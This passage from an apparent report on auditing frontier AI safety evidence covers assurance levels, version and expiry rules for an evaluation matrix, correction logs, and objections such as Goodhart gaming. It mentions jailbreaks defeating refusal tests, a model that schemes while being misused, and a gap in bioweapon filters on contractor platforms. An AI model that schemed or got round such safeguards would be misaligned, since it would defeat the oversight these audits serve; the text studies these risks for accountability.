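One authentic record is enough to prove that somebody ran a test, but proving that nobody did requires a complete view of the company. At AAL-2, an auditor could therefore replace "no published result found" with "the company ran this test in May and keeps the result confidential", but usually not with "nobody ran this test".

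In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and AAL-2 possible by mid-2026 with investment. They thought the two higher levels might be ready in 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in demand for audits. But they also state what each level can't detect. An AAL-1 auditor, for example, would miss any intentional concealment.

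The deadlines Stan lists for the White House accord require companies to hire an auditor but don't specify an assurance level. The first question to ask about any audit under the accord should therefore be what level of assurance it provides.

### Version numbers and expiry

A matrix needs a two-part version number. In version 2.3, for example, the 2 would change when the auditor alters the rows, columns or grading rules, after which old and new totals are no longer comparable. The 3 would change when only the evidence changes. Each record already includes the version of the source document, and that version matters for outside reviews too. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and recommended the first review because it covers the report as originally received.

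Results also need expiry rules. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on and to downgrade the conclusion automatically when one of them changes. Staufer and colleagues give heavy fine-tuning, new system components and a new deployment context as examples of such changes. The rules below apply this idea to a matrix.

| Change | Mark "needs review" | Leave as current |
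|---|---|---|
| New model version | Everything, in a new copy of the matrix | The old model's own matrix |
| New tools or network access | Low capability scores, safeguard tests and propensity tests in that context | High capability scores |
| Looser filters or new exemptions | Results with safeguards on | Results with safeguards off |
| A new jailbreak or better elicitation method | Low capability scores and safeguard tests it could affect | High capability scores |
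| No announced change for six months | Low capability scores and safeguard tests | High capability scores |

The last rule exists because developers can change a system prompt or filter without telling anyone. Six months is a judgment call, but it matches the longest interval between Anthropic's risk reports.

Google uses a more permissive rule. If Gemini 2.5 Pro stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular test do too. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case object that some of the abilities in question make products more useful, so the company is working to improve them.

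A result under review keeps its grade but no longer counts toward current coverage. In the Astra audit, for example, the weapons and cyberattack cells under chat both rely on refusal tests. If somebody published a jailbreak that reliably defeated Astra's refusals, both results would go under review, and current coverage would drop from ten of 18 cells (56%) to eight (44%).

### Corrections and the change log

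An update records that something has changed since the last version, while a correction records that an entry was wrong when the auditor made it. Readers need to know the difference, because frequent corrections are a reason to trust the matrix less.

Anthropic has had to correct its own work in this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters against biological misuse did not cover the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February risk report had omitted these platforms, so in August the company changed its February rating from "very low" to "low".

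The same discovery would also require a correction to the working layout, which marks weapons under internal use as "not applicable" on the grounds that outsiders have no access to the developer's internal systems. That assumption was wrong for Anthropic. An auditor who had written down the reason for the exclusion would know which cell to reopen.

A change log for an invented model might look like this:

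| Date | Cell | Before | After | Type and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Cyberattack, tool use | 2 | 3 | Update: the developer published the missing number of attempts |
| 11 March | Weapons, chat | 3 | 2 | Correction: the margin of error belonged to another model |
| 2 April | Weapons, internal use | Not applicable | 0 | Correction: outside contractors had access |

The log should include a contact address for corrections and record rejected requests as well as accepted ones. If a developer disputes a grade and the auditor keeps it, readers should be able to see both arguments.

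### Objections to using and publishing a matrix

Developers may fill empty cells with weak tests. Brundage and colleagues warn of this risk, citing Goodhart's law, the tendency of people who must meet a target to optimise the measurement instead of the outcome behind it. A real result can also look better in the table than it should. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. Whatever grade the survey receives, its separate entry for support is "leaves open", which helps only if readers look beyond the number.

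A full table may also give false reassurance. An auditor can be right about a company's flagship product and miss a riskier internal model, and parts that are safe alone can be dangerous together. Printing the model's name, the date and the words "published evidence, not safety" inside the table helps, because people share images of tables without the surrounding text, but it won't stop every misreading. For an audience that wants a simple pass or fail, it may be wiser to publish only the list of gaps.

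The objection about unknown threats is harder to answer, since no fixed list can include threats nobody has thought of. The matrix can also miss known threats. DeepMind's framework covers misuse and misalignment separately but not a person misusing a model that is also scheming, and the working layout has the same weakness. Two of the five risks that the surveyed experts rated most severe, competition between developers and concentration of power, also have no row, because a test of one model reveals little about them. Before each new edition, an auditor can catch some omissions by asking outsiders to suggest paths to harm and by reviewing recent incidents that fit no cell. Anthropic concluded from the contractor case that it was more likely to have other, similar problems it didn't know about, and an auditor should assume the same about the matrix.

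Finally, a public list of gaps might help attackers. The danger is usually small, because "no published test found" doesn't mean the defences are weak, and an attacker can try the model directly. But an auditor may find an actual hole in the safeguards. While Anthropic's contractor platforms were unprotected, an attacker could probably have got in by taking a job with a vendor, so publishing that gap would have been reckless. The auditor should report such a hole privately, agree on a deadline for fixing it, and publish afterwards without details that would help someone exploit a similar hole elsewhere.
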